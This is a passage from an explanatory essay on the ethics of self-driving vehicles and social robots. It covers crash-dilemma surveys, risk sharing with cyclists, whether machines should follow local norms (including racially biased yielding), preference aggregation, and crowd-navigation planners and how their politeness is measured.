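Some critics reject basing rules on such answers at all. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) titled their letter to *Nature* "'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking". In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), John Harris accuses the researchers of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about what the vehicles can do and about the nature of morality and law. Harris particularly objects to using findings about what the public prefers to decide how vehicles are programmed.

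Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat their data as the final word, and in Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass* they write that what people prefer may not be wise or just policy. They argue that people must be willing to buy the vehicles and tolerate them on the road, so a government should know in advance which rules will cause outrage. This is a weaker claim than the one Harris attacks, but it still requires participants' answers to predict how people would react to a real crash, and choices between cartoon figures may be a poor guide to that. A later section discusses how far public preferences should bind designers.

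The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving had already written rules for such crashes in 2017. Awad and colleagues describe them as the first official guidance of this kind and compare them with the public's answers.

| Question | German rules | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals? | Human life has priority | Strong preference for humans |
| More lives or fewer? | Left open | Strong preference for more lives |
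| Young or old? | No distinction by age or other personal features | Strong preference for the young |

The commission also ruled that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. The rule would protect a bystander on the pavement from a vehicle that swerved to save its passengers. It applies less clearly to someone who crosses on red, since that person helped create the danger. Awad and colleagues think differences in how far people tolerate illegal crossing could make the rule harder to apply outside Germany.

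The conflict over age is less serious than it looks. If Bigman and Gray are right, most people would accept the German rule once they could choose equal treatment. If the slider results are right, then after a vehicle killed a child to save an older person, a government that had adopted the rule would have to explain why it had ruled out the choice many people would have made.

### From crashes to everyday risk

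The Moral Machine scenarios also assume that the vehicle knows exactly who is in front of it and who will die. Awad and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, but say they needed the assumption to keep the experiment manageable. Dropping it can change the answer. If staying on course would certainly kill three people and swerving would certainly kill one, most people would swerve. But if staying has only a 10% chance of killing the three and swerving has a 50% chance of killing the one, the expected number of deaths is 0.3 for staying and 0.5 for swerving, so it is better to stay.

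Nobody knows how often drivers face a true dilemma, because those who die can't report it and those who survive may not have noticed. Awad and colleagues argue that society needs a rule however rare such cases are. But a self-driving vehicle also divides risk between road users on every ordinary trip, whenever it adjusts how much room it leaves them.

Suppose a vehicle overtakes a cyclist while a car comes the other way. The more room it leaves the cyclist, the closer it gets to the car. The table gives invented numbers of serious injuries per 10 million such manoeuvres.

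| Gap left for the cyclist | Injuries to cyclists | Injuries to people in oncoming cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 1.5 m | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2.0 m | 3 | 11 | 14 |

A vehicle that minimises total injuries would leave cyclists a gap of 1.0 m, and cyclists would suffer eight of the nine injuries. A vehicle that protects whoever is at greatest risk, or one that shares the risk equally, would leave 1.5 m. At 2.0 m the cyclist is safest, but people in the car are at much greater risk. Over millions of journeys, the choice of gap determines who gets hurt, even though no single journey involves a decision to kill anyone and the vehicle doesn't need to know anybody's age or status.

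Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues have proposed that a vehicle should estimate such risks for every path it could take, then weigh several principles together, including low total risk, equal treatment and protection for whoever is worst off. The weights are moral choices. In the example, a vehicle that counted an injury to a cyclist as one and a half times as bad as an injury to a car occupant would leave 1.5 m.

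Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl asked a representative sample of people in Germany how a self-driving vehicle should position itself in everyday traffic. Participants were willing to accept some risk to themselves for the benefit of other road users, rather than only wanting to avoid collisions as far as possible. The study is more relevant to daily driving than the crash scenarios are, but a survey in one country can't show whether people elsewhere would share risk in the same way. Researchers could find out by giving the same task to people in Japan, Brazil and the US.

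They would need to keep the traffic the same in each version. If the oncoming vehicle in the example were a motorcycle, and its rider were four times as likely to be hurt as the people in a car, the rider's figures would be 4, 20 and 44. A vehicle that protects whoever is at greatest risk would then leave the cyclist 1.0 m instead of 1.5 m. It would pass cyclists more closely in a city full of motorcycles than in a city full of cars, even if people in both cities wanted it to follow the same moral rule.

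## When should a machine follow a local norm, and when should it not?

A self-driving vehicle that applied the same moral rule everywhere would still have to drive differently in different cities, because the traffic differs. Deciding what the vehicle should do is harder where local people follow a rule its designers think is wrong. Measuring local behaviour more carefully won't help, since the designers may already know exactly what people do.

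### Disagreement, relativism and tolerance

Someone who tells designers to respect local values may be relying on any of three claims that the philosopher David Wong distinguishes in *Moral relativism* (1998).

| Claim | Wong's name for it | Applied to stopping for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Societies disagree widely about central moral values | Descriptive relativism | People in two cities disagree about whether drivers ought to stop |
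| There is no single true or most justified morality | Meta-ethical relativism | Neither city need be mistaken |
| It is wrong to judge or interfere with people who live by a different morality | Normative relativism | Outsiders should leave each city's custom alone |

Disagreement alone does not make relativism true. Wong is a relativist, but in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023) he accepts that people may disagree because they lack evidence or overlook facts that would hurt their self-esteem. Suppose drivers in one town think it harmless to pass a cyclist with half a metre to spare, and drivers in the next town think it wrong. If the first town's drivers have never cycled in traffic, they may just be mistaken about the danger.

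People sometimes behave differently without disagreeing. In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), the relativist Gilbert Harman gives the example of Jack, who ought to drive on the left in England, and Mary, who ought to drive on the right in France. Both may be following the same principle, which is to drive on the side that law and custom designate.

The fact that other people reject your values doesn't imply that you should tolerate theirs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, even relativism doesn't imply tolerance, because if moral truth varies between societies, "people ought to be tolerant" may be true in one society and false in another. Someone who believes in a single true morality, on the other hand, can think that it includes tolerance.

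Wong once tried to get from relativism to tolerance by adding the principle that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify it to them, assuming they were rational and well informed. If relativism is true, such a justification will be missing more often, so the principle protects more practices. But the principle is itself a moral claim, and some societies may reject it.

Tolerance would not settle what a machine should do anyway, because tolerating a practice means leaving people free to follow it, which does not require joining in. If a vehicle stops for every pedestrian in a city where drivers rarely stop, other drivers can mostly carry on as before.

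Harman's own theory gives little support to copying local custom. He argues that a moral demand applies to a person only if they accept it, or would accept it if not for ignorance, bad reasoning or some similar failing. He even says that the demand not to kill doesn't apply to some professional criminals. Few people will agree with that, but if he is right, the moral demands on an engineer depend on what the engineer accepts, not on what drivers in the destination city accept. An engineer who thinks it wrong to treat people unequally because of their race is still bound by that principle when the vehicle goes abroad.

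Wong defends a more moderate relativism that allows a "bounded plurality" of justified moralities, in the words of his 2023 book's summary. In his view, moralities exist to help people cooperate and to keep each person's motives in some order, and not all of them succeed. Some of the successful ones put relationships and community first, while others prioritize personal autonomy and rights. If a patrol robot finds a confused old man in a park at night, it might be considerate to call his daughter straight away in a community that puts family first, but where autonomy comes first, the robot should ask him before it contacts anyone. On Wong's view, neither community need be wrong, but it would be much harder to defend a community that wanted the robot to ignore the man because old people don't matter.

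Anyone who wants a machine to follow "the local morality" has to say whose morality that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people belong to several groups at once, and that there is no objective way to determine which group has authority over them. A delivery robot in Berlin could follow the customs of Germany, of the neighbourhood, or of the wheelchair users who need the pavement clear, and choosing among them is itself a moral decision.

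### The case for fitting in

People cross, merge and overtake based on what they expect others to do, and they can't work this out afresh with every vehicle. On a road with two lanes in each direction where drivers don't normally stop for pedestrians, a vehicle that stops may lead a pedestrian to step out in front of a car in the next lane. The pedestrian would have been safer if the vehicle had kept going, as other drivers do.

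The safety argument for conforming is strong, but it supports following a custom only as far as people's safety depends on it. The vehicle could brake early and stop well short of the crossing, so that drivers in the next lane can see the pedestrian. A vehicle that always stops also becomes easy to predict once people have learned to recognise it. Defenders of conforming can answer that some people may be hurt before they learn.

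Residents also have a claim to decide how their own streets work, and a company that programs its machines to follow its home town's customs everywhere takes that decision from them. However, customs such as drivers ignoring pedestrians were never put to a vote, and Bicchieri's work shows that people can keep following a norm that most of them privately dislike. Where a law exists, it is usually better evidence of what the community decided. If the legislature is corrupt or the traffic code is decades out of date, the law is weaker evidence, and a habit that thousands of people follow every day may suit the street better.

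Conforming can also show respect. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 specialists, one of whom, a social scientist, wanted vehicles to adapt to local customs about who yields. This expert said that Dutch and American cyclists may both want to avoid harm but behave differently at a pedestrian crossing. A machine that ignored such differences could seem arrogant even if it put nobody at risk. But people in the same city don't all want the same thing, and a vehicle that copies local drivers in ignoring pedestrians shows respect only to the drivers.

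### The case against

A right that depended on local custom would not protect the people whom custom treats badly. If wheelchair users have a right to use the pavement, a delivery robot should not stop across a dropped kerb, even in a city where people usually park there.

Someone who favours conforming can accept this and still argue that rights leave a lot open. People in two countries may agree that a robot should respect their privacy but disagree about whether it may greet them by name. Custom then determines what respecting the right involves. This seems reasonable, and it is the idea behind one form of ethical pluralism, in which cultures share a principle but interpret it differently. However, somebody still has to judge whether a given custom interprets the principle or is an excuse for ignoring it.

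Local norms can also be unfair to people who follow them. One theory bases moral authority on agreement within a society, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people with little power may sensibly accept a bad bargain. The objection applies well to "pedestrians wait for cars", one of the two stable customs described earlier. Pedestrians wait because a car weighs more than a tonne, so their waiting is not evidence that they think the custom is fair. Because people expect cars to keep going, a self-driving vehicle has to take care when it stops, but this expectation does not justify failing to stop.

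Outsiders can be wrong about what a disadvantaged group wants, which is a reason to ask its members (a later section covers how). Members may care less about who goes first than about how close the vehicle comes to them.

Some customs are dangerous. One expert whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed, an American safety consultant, said that vehicles should obey the law at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore it. But depending on the rule, one law-abiding vehicle among drivers who break it can also be a hazard.

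### Passing on the local side

A machine should clearly follow the local norm about which side to pass people on. Passing on either side wrongs nobody, but a machine that picks the unusual side immediately gets in people's way. Predictability, self-government and respect are all reasons to follow the norm, and none of the arguments against conforming applies.

Even the convention of keeping to one side can have exceptions. If it would take a cleaning robot along the raised paving that blind people follow with a cane, the robot should leave the strip clear and pass on the other side, as a considerate person would. The convention is worth following because it helps people get past each other, and there it doesn't help the blind pedestrian.

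### Driving at the prevailing speed

Suppose the limit on a city street is 50 km/h and most drivers do 60. A vehicle that keeps to the limit may provoke tailgating and impatient overtaking. The consultant who wanted vehicles to obey the law at roundabouts also thought they should match the traffic, even above the limit, when keeping rigidly to the rule would increase risk. These opinions are consistent if safety is the test in both cases.

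Driving faster to match the traffic may reduce the risk to people in vehicles, but it increases the risk to people on foot, who gain nothing from the faster journey. A self-driving vehicle that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 20.7 metres from 50 km/h and about 28.2 metres from 60 km/h. If a child runs out 21 metres ahead, the vehicle stops just in time from 50 km/h, but from 60 km/h it hits the child at about 36 km/h.

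A motorway has hardly any pedestrians, so the case for matching the traffic is much stronger there. It would still need evidence, beyond one expert's opinion, that a vehicle keeping to the limit in the slow lane causes more crashes than it prevents. A fleet that speeds also makes speeding more normal. If the limit is dangerous, it would be better for the authorities to raise it, or openly allow a small margin, than for a company to decide privately which laws its vehicles will break.

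The experts were nevertheless willing to let a vehicle break some rules. Suryana and colleagues showed them a video of a vehicle stuck behind a cyclist on a road with solid double yellow lines, which vehicles must not cross. The cyclist was going half as fast as the vehicle, the passenger might be late for a meeting, and the opposite lane was empty. Several experts said that the vehicle should overtake. They argued that following closely would stress the cyclist and that holding up traffic could create risks. Only one expert, a specialist in the law, said outright that it should stay behind.

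In effect, the experts treated safety as non-negotiable and the law as conditional, although some had earlier called obeying traffic rules a moral baseline. The video makes overtaking look safer than it may be. According to its description, the lines were there for safety reasons and no safe passing zone was visible. A lane that looks empty may also be occupied beyond the range of the vehicle's sensors. All but one of the experts worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain, so they are a narrow group to consult about how machines should behave elsewhere.

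### Yielding less often to some people

Copying local drivers is hardest to defend when they treat some pedestrians worse than others. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, had three Black and three white men take turns using a marked crossing without signals in Portland, Oregon. Over 88 trials, twice as many cars passed the Black men before a driver stopped, and the Black men waited 32% longer than the white men. With only six men in the study, some of the gap could come from how a particular person stood or walked.

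*Walking While Black* (Kahn, 2017) reports a second experiment, at another Portland junction, that included women. The crossing was unmarked at first, and drivers treated everyone badly, stopping in only about 18% of trials although Oregon law counts every intersection as a crossing. After the city painted the crossing, more drivers stopped, but how readily they stopped now depended on the pedestrian's race and gender, and more cars passed Black men. Drivers also stopped closer to Black pedestrians, often past the stop line.

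Drivers' racial bias can vary between neighbourhoods. Denning's *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities* describes another study that found no significant racial difference at a crossing in a low-income area. At a crossing in a high-income area, more cars drove past a Black woman who was already in the road than at the low-income one. Results for the white pedestrian did not differ significantly between the two crossings.

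These experiments involved human drivers and do not show that any self-driving vehicle has copied the bias, but one could. Developers train many driving programs to imitate people, adjusting each program until its actions match recordings of human driving. Suppose the recorded drivers stop for 60% of white pedestrians and 40% of Black pedestrians. A program that reproduces these rates copies the bias, while one that always takes the most likely action for each group makes it worse by stopping for every white pedestrian and no Black ones.

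This can happen even if nobody tells the program anyone's race. Skin colour is visible in the camera images, and the program may use it if it helps predict what drivers do. Developers could replace each pedestrian with a plain outline, but the program might still learn to stop less often in streets where mostly Black people walk.

Even someone who thinks that machines should follow every local social norm has no reason to make them copy Portland drivers' habit of making Black pedestrians wait longer. On Bicchieri's account, a social norm requires people to believe that others think they should follow it. Few Portland drivers would say that they ought to treat Black pedestrians this way, and many may not know that they do. The habit is a regularity in how people drive, and a program that learns only from driving can't distinguish a regularity from a norm. Pedestrians are also part of the local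 culture, and in Kahn's focus groups, Black residents described the stress of dealing with drivers who seemed to be treating them differently because of their race.

Suppose instead that people in some city openly agreed that drivers should stop for the rich but not the poor. This would be a social norm, but the case for following it would still be weak. Predictability offers little support, because surprising a poor pedestrian by braking early is fairly safe, whereas driving on the wrong side of the road can kill someone. Self-government and respect would support the norm only if poor residents counted for less.

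Kahn recommends leaving human drivers less discretion, for example by installing flashing beacons. Developers can limit a vehicle's discretion more directly by fixing in advance whom it stops for, and using recordings of local drivers only to learn details such as how early to brake. They could check the result by repeating the Portland experiment with their own vehicle and measuring whether and where it stops.

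### One rule for people who disagree

Reasonable people disagree about many of the choices a machine must make. In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed that a vehicle should settle moral dilemmas by something like a vote. They used the Moral Machine answers of about 1.3 million people to estimate how much weight each person gave to features of a dilemma, such as age or the number of lives. They averaged these weights into one model of society's preferences. The vehicle would choose the option this model ranked highest, even in a situation nobody had voted on. However, averaging can override a minority.

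Suppose a town of 100 people has to decide how much noise a pavement robot should make. Ninety residents can see it coming and would like it to be silent. Ten are blind and need to hear it. Everyone scores each option from 0 to 10.

| Option | Score from each sighted resident | Score from each blind resident | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Quiet hum | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Loud beep | 2 | 10 | 2.8 |

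The silent robot has the highest average, although it is useless to the blind residents and everybody would have been fairly happy with the hum.

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options society should consent to. There may be several or none. Each person ranks the options and says which they find acceptable. The paper gives three reasons for ruling an option out: too few people accept it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

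Suppose the residents accept anything they score at 5 or more. Only ten people accept the beep, so it fails for lack of support. The protection for minorities lets a group block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and the share of options they all prefer to it is larger than the share of people outside the group. The blind residents all prefer two of the three options, or 67%, to silence, but they can't block it because 90% of the town is outside their group. They would have to make up more than a third of the town.

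The people who reject silence are protected only because everyone accepts the hum, which rules silence out. If 11 sighted residents found the hum unbearable, it would no longer have unanimous support. Dong and colleagues' method would then compare the two options by counting the people who accept one but not the other. Eleven people would accept silence but not the hum, and ten would accept the hum but not silence, so silence would win. This count gives being annoyed by a robot the same weight as being hit by one.

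The veto also depends on how many options are on the list. With 100 options instead of three, the ten blind residents could block the nine they liked least, if they agreed on which ones. Whoever writes the list therefore has a lot of power over the result.

Dong and colleagues also tested their methods on the Moral Machine data, with 137 countries as the voters. They estimated how much 24 moral features mattered in each country and used these weights to score 100 randomly generated policies. They inferred which policies each country would accept instead of asking its residents. In half of the 60 runs, they assumed that a country accepted its 20, 30 or 40 highest-scoring policies. In the other half, they assumed that it accepted any policy that matched its preference in more than half of the dilemmas where that preference was strong.

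In every run, at least one policy was acceptable to all 137 countries. No method tested, including simple majority approval, allowed a policy that a minority of countries should have been able to block. This fits the earlier finding that countries differ more in how strongly their moral preferences lean than in which way they lean.

A global vote may still fail to protect minorities. Treating each country as one voter averages out disagreements within that country before the vote, and gives a small country as much weight as India. When the voters were 301 individuals with views on who should receive a donated kidney, majority approval failed to protect a minority in 37 of 60 runs.

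Designers have the strongest obligation to follow public preferences on questions like the robot's hum, where people are affected differently and no answer treats anyone as less important. A town could also reasonably vote on how fast a robot may travel on the pavement or how late at night it may work. It should not vote on whether a vehicle must stop as readily for Black pedestrians as for white ones, whatever the result would be.

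## How does a robot find a considerate path through a crowd?

A town can limit a pavement robot's speed and noise, but the robot still has to choose its path among moving people. In what engineers call social navigation, the robot plans a path that avoids collisions and also respects people's comfort and expectations. Most methods follow the same cycle.

### One decision cycle

A delivery robot drives down a hospital corridor at 1 m/s. A woman is walking towards it, and two colleagues stand talking by a door.

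The robot first has to detect the people around it. *Social robot navigation* (Alyassi, Cadena et al., 2025) reviews the usual methods. Software looks for people in camera images, or for pairs of legs in laser scanner readings. A tracking program gives each person an identity, follows them even if something briefly hides them, and works out their speed and direction. Few planners also work out that the two colleagues belong together.

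Next, the robot predicts where everyone will go. The simplest method assumes that people carry on as they are:

future position = current position + velocity × time

If the woman is 6 m away and walking towards the robot at 1.2 m/s, the robot predicts that she will be 2.4 m nearer in two seconds. Programs trained on recordings of pedestrians forecast paths more accurately, but this doesn't always help. One planner that Alyassi and colleagues describe performed about as well with such a program as it did by assuming that people keep the same speed and direction.

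The robot then scores candidate paths. Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, give a general formula, whose main part is:

cost = λ₁ × (distance from goal) + λ₂ × (collision risk) + λ₃ × (social cost)

The planner rules out any path that comes closer than a fixed minimum distance to a person's predicted position, then picks the remaining path with the lowest weighted total. The λs are the weights, and λ₃ determines how much politeness counts relative to speed. A hospital could lower λ₃ when the robot is carrying an emergency drug.

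One common social cost puts a hill of discomfort around each person. If the hill is round, its height at distance *d* is

*s* × e^(−*d*²/2*w*²)

where *s* is a score for how much care the person needs and *w* is the width of the hill. Suppose that *w* is 0.5 m, each extra metre of travel costs 1, and only the closest point of the path counts. Driving straight on would take the robot within 0.5 m of the woman. Going round would add 0.8 m and keep it 1.2 m away. With a score of 3, driving straight on costs 1.8 and going round costs 1.0, so the robot goes round. With a score of 1, the costs are 0.6 and 0.9, so it drives straight past her.

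Finally, the robot carries out only the first step of the chosen path, then measures everything again and makes a new plan. Cai and colleagues put the usual rate at about ten times a second or more, so this robot travels at most 10 cm between plans. If the woman steps aside, the next plan accounts for her new direction. But a planner that records only positions and speeds can't distinguish between her stepping aside out of courtesy and because the robot startled her.

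### Pushes and pulls

An older method needs no list of candidate paths. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, describe people as if forces were acting on them. A walker accelerates towards the velocity they would like to have, and away from other people:

acceleration = (desired velocity − current velocity)/τ + the sum of all pushes

Here τ is the time a walker takes to adjust, which Helbing and Molnár set at 0.5 seconds. The push from a person who is standing still falls exponentially with distance:

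push = *A* × e^(−*d*/*B*)

*A*, the strength of the push, works out at 7 m/s², and *B*, its range, at 0.3 m. The push around a walking person reaches further along the direction of travel, because the person needs room for the next step. Walls push too, and people outside a walker's field of view have half the usual effect.

With these few rules, simulated crowds behaved much like real ones. People walking in opposite directions formed lanes, and groups on either side of a narrow door took turns to go through, although nobody had programmed them to do either.

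A robot can steer with the same equation, but how considerately it moves then depends heavily on the range. The table describes a hypothetical robot with a desired speed of 1 m/s in a corridor where two strangers are waiting against opposite walls, each 0.8 m from the robot's line of travel. The strength stays at 7 m/s² and only the range changes.

| Range *B* | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0.2 m | Drives between them at almost full speed |
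| 0.5 m | Slows to about 0.5 m/s just before it reaches them, then speeds up |
| 1.0 m | Stops about 1.7 m short and stays there until somebody moves |

With a range of 0.5 m, most people would probably find the robot polite. At 0.2 m, it would seem to ignore people. At 1.0 m, the combined push from the two strangers cancels the pull of the goal, so the robot can't move even though the gap is wide enough.

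### Why robots freeze

Robots with sensible settings also get stuck. In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described what they called the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is dense enough, the planner classifies every path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves, even though there is usually a way through.

Uncertainty about people's movements seems the obvious cause. If a planner's estimate of someone's walking speed could be wrong by 0.3 m/s, its estimate of their position could be wrong by 0.9 m after three seconds. With ten people in a corridor, their possible positions soon cover the whole floor. Many engineers therefore tried to predict each person's movements more precisely.

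Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that even perfect predictions of each person would not solve the problem. Suppose two friends walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 3 m wide, leaving 75 cm free along each wall. The robot is 60 cm wide and its planner requires 15 cm of clearance on each side, or 90 cm in total. If the planner correctly predicts where the friends would walk in an empty corridor, it finds no path. In reality, they would see the robot and move over by the missing 15 cm, as they would for a person.

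Trautman's solution is to predict everyone's path together, including the robot's own. The planner first works out how likely each path is by itself. It multiplies these probabilities, and then multiplies the result by a further factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

1 − α × e^(−*d*/2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly people avoid each other. If α is 1, the factor is zero when two walkers would be in the same spot and close to 1 when they are far apart. This makes a future in which everyone walks straight on and collides very improbable, and one in which the friends move over a little and the robot keeps to the wall much more likely. The planner picks the most probable combination of paths, and the robot follows its own path from that combination.

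Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested planners on a robot in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other. This happened in 63% of 126 runs with a planner that predicted each person separately, and in 19% of 108 runs with the full cooperative planner. With separate predictions, the robot often crept along the walls and had trouble there.

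The experiment is more than a decade old, so its failure rates are weak evidence about robots today. But the mistake it exposed is still common. Alyassi and colleagues describe recent safety-focused planners that predict how pedestrians will move as if the robot were not there, which makes the robot too cautious.

People can only make room for a robot they have noticed. In the cafeteria, the first version was nearly invisible to diners when the crowd exceeded about 0.3 people per square metre, so the team built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

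Relying on cooperation can also be unfair, because moving over by 15 cm is harder for someone with a walking frame than for a student. People may also make more room for a machine in some places than in others, and a planner with the cafeteria's settings would still be tuned to the habits of one American campus.

### Rules, training and language models

A person writes the rules of the social force model, but many newer planners learn theirs, either by copying recorded behaviour or by trial and error in a simulator that rewards progress and penalises collisions. Alyassi and colleagues compared three hand-written planners with six learned ones in simulated crowds. The hand-written ones were the social force model; ORCA, in which everyone shares responsibility for avoiding a collision; and the dynamic window approach, which repeatedly picks a safe speed and turn for the next moment.

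| Simulated scene | Hand-written and learned planners compared |
|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles only | No collisions by either; learned planners faster overall, but some ran out of time |
| Doorway | Learned planners safer, with fewer collisions |
| Corridor | About equal |
| Crossing flows of people | Learned planners reached the goal more often |
| Open space, random movement | Learned planners smoother and more successful; hand-written ones faster, with more collisions |
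| Open space, movement based on recordings | Learned planners safer and equally fast |

The most successful planner overall was a learned one that predicted people's paths. The hand-written planners did worse, even though they had everyone's exact position from the simulator. But the learned planners had trained in the same simulator, on the same kinds of scene. Most of the simulated people also moved according to the social force model or ORCA. Alyassi and colleagues accept that such crowds don't capture the many ways people respond to a robot.

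Even when a robot learns by training, someone still has to write down the norms. One 2017 system in the review earned a reward for overtaking on the left. The reward applied only when the robot was faster than a person who was up to 3 m ahead, up to 1 m to the side and heading in roughly the same direction. The robot learned how to overtake, but its designers chose the side, so it would have learned the wrong convention for a country where people overtake on the right.

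The newest planners use a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images. It can recognise things that a map of obstacles leaves out, such as a swinging bag or a queue. *G2-Nav* (Liao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared two such planners with four others in a crowded campus corridor 150 m long. Each planner made six trips. A supervisor paused the robot when it was about to hit something or tried to enter an off-limits car park.

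| Planner | How it works | Time within 0.3 m of any obstacle | Average trip | Pauses in six trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic window | Hand-written rules | 11.9 s | 392 s | 2 |
| Social force | Hand-written rules | 4.4 s | 352 s | 16 |
| PeopleAsPlanner | Follows pedestrians going its way | 8.1 s | 322 s | 13 |
| CityWalker | Learned from videos of people walking | 16.6 s | 403 s | 24 |
| path-etiquette | Language model picks a path | 10.2 s | 518 s | 21 |
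| G2-Nav | Language model scores people and ground | 6.9 s | 278 s | 0 |

In this corridor CityWalker, the learned planner, needed the most pauses, while the simple dynamic window approach needed only two. This is a reason not to assume that a planner will do as well among real people as in a simulator. It doesn't directly contradict the simulated results, because CityWalker learned from web videos and none of the planners in the simulator did.

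The last two planners used the same language model, yet one needed 21 pauses and the other none. The difference lies in what they asked it to do. In path-etiquette, the model chooses among paths that another program has proposed. In G2-Nav, it marks where the robot may drive and scores each person from 1 to 5, and an ordinary planner turns these scores into hills of cost like those described above. Someone the model has not yet assessed gets a 3. People walking the robot's way can get −1, which draws the robot towards them, because they may show which side to keep to. (A later section covers how machines learn local norms.)

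This arrangement also handles delay better. The model took four seconds on average to reply, enough time for a robot moving at 1 m/s to travel 4 m. G2-Nav keeps driving on the latest scores while it waits, and uses a separate laser check to react to anything that suddenly appears. A smaller model could shorten the wait. *E-SocialNav* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model trained for this task chose socially acceptable actions more reliably than GPT-4o and Claude did without such training.

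G2-Nav's developers ran the corridor test themselves, and it included only six trips in one place. They chose the weights in its cost formula by trying combinations on a single recording of a robot driven by a person. The robot's balance between speed and politeness may therefore partly reflect how that person drove that day.

### What people want from a small cart

*What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2021) asked pedestrians what they wanted, which neither comparison did. Its online survey showed 116 people in the US and Canada sketches of nine situations involving a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or airport. About half imagined being a pedestrian near the cart, and the rest imagined riding in it.

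| Situation | What participants preferred |
|---|---|
| Cart comes up behind one pedestrian, with space on both sides | No clear preference among pedestrians |
| Cart meets one pedestrian head-on, with space on both sides | No clear preference among pedestrians |
| Cart is stuck behind a pedestrian, with no room to pass | Pedestrians would move right to let it by; passengers wanted it to stay behind |
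| Everyone in a corridor walks the cart's way | Pedestrians wanted it on the left; passengers wanted it out of the middle |
| A group walking the cart's way blocks it | Follow the group rather than ask to get through |
| A pedestrian crosses the cart's path | Stop or slow down rather than swerve |
| Two groups walk in opposite directions | Join the group going the cart's way |
| Cart turns at a junction | Show the turn with flashing lights or a path projected on the floor |
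| A child is running about | Stop completely rather than steer round |

Participants applied the rules of the road indoors. Many who wanted the cart on the left explained that faster vehicles belong there. This makes sense where people drive on the right, but in Britain or Japan the same reasoning would put the cart on the right. Golchoubian and colleagues say that such preferences depend heavily on culture.

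The stuck cart is relevant to the freezing robot problem. The pedestrians' answers seem to support Trautman's assumption that people will make room. But they often gave fear as the reason, saying they disliked having the cart behind them or worried that it would hit them. Among those who imagined riding in it, 11 said that a cart shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way. A planner that learned only that people step aside would keep driving toward them even when they moved out of fear.

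The preference for slowing down over swerving also fits poorly with planners that mainly steer round people. A developer could add a penalty for sideways movement, but it would be sensible to test this with a real cart first, since the participants saw only sketches from above and couldn't judge the cart's speed or size. The survey also had no version with a human driver, so it can't show which of these preferences are specific to machines.

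### How do researchers measure politeness?

One common measure is how long a robot spends inside people's personal space, which researchers usually define as a circle of fixed size. Another is path irregularity, or how far the robot strays from a straight line, since a robot that weaves is hard to predict. Alyassi and colleagues also list how legible the robot's movements are.

Some researchers compare the robot's path with the one a human operator took in the same place. On recorded trips, G2-Nav's planned paths were 0.55 m from the operator's on average. Removing its emergency laser check, a safety feature, improved the average to 0.48 m. The operators had not needed to brake suddenly, so any emergency braking by the robot counted against it. This measure also penalises a robot for passing someone on the left when the operator passed on the right, even if nobody would have minded. *MAction-SocialNav*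 (2025) similarly criticises methods that assume a single correct action, and its own model can propose several.

Asking people is more direct. The cart survey used a standard questionnaire about how safe the cart's behaviour seemed. Ratings can reflect things that distance measures leave out, such as the unease of being followed. But people in different countries may use rating scales differently, and passers-by seldom stop to fill in a form. Alyassi and colleagues suggest reading comfort from facial expressions and body language instead. Researchers would then have to check whether discomfort looks the same everywhere.

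A fixed circle of personal space has a cultural standard built in. Imagine two robots that each drive at 1 m/s past a man standing in a hall. Robot A drives straight and passes 0.6 m from him, while Robot B swings out to 1.3 m. If personal space ends at 0.5 m, neither robot intrudes, and A scores better because its path is straighter. If it ends at 1.2 m, the same two passes are scored differently, because A now intrudes for 2.1 seconds and B scores better.

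Whoever picks the radius therefore decides which robot counts as polite, and no radius is neutral, because preferred distances differ between countries and among people in the same country. A benchmark with a 1.2 m circle would favour robots that take up half a narrow pavement to avoid people who wouldn't have minded them coming closer. With a 0.5 m circle, a robot could get a perfect score in a town where most people found it pushy.

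The choice of minimum distance matters even more when a robot is trained with a penalty for coming too close, because changing the distance later may mean retraining the robot. In a hand-written planner, an engineer can change it in a settings file. Benchmark results could include how close each robot came to each person, so that a city could apply its own threshold.

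## How does a self-driving vehicle negotiate with people on the road?

A robot that misjudges someone in a corridor usually causes only awkwardness, but the same kind of misunderstanding at the kerb can kill. In Britain, a pedestrian waiting to cross a street has no priority if there is no crossing or junction nearby, so a self-driving vehicle may either stop or go first. If the pedestrian leans forward, the vehicle may slow down, which may in turn lead the pedestrian to step out. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* describes such encounters as quick negotiations in which people communicate through movement or explicit signals such as the horn.

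### How much does the other person's time count?

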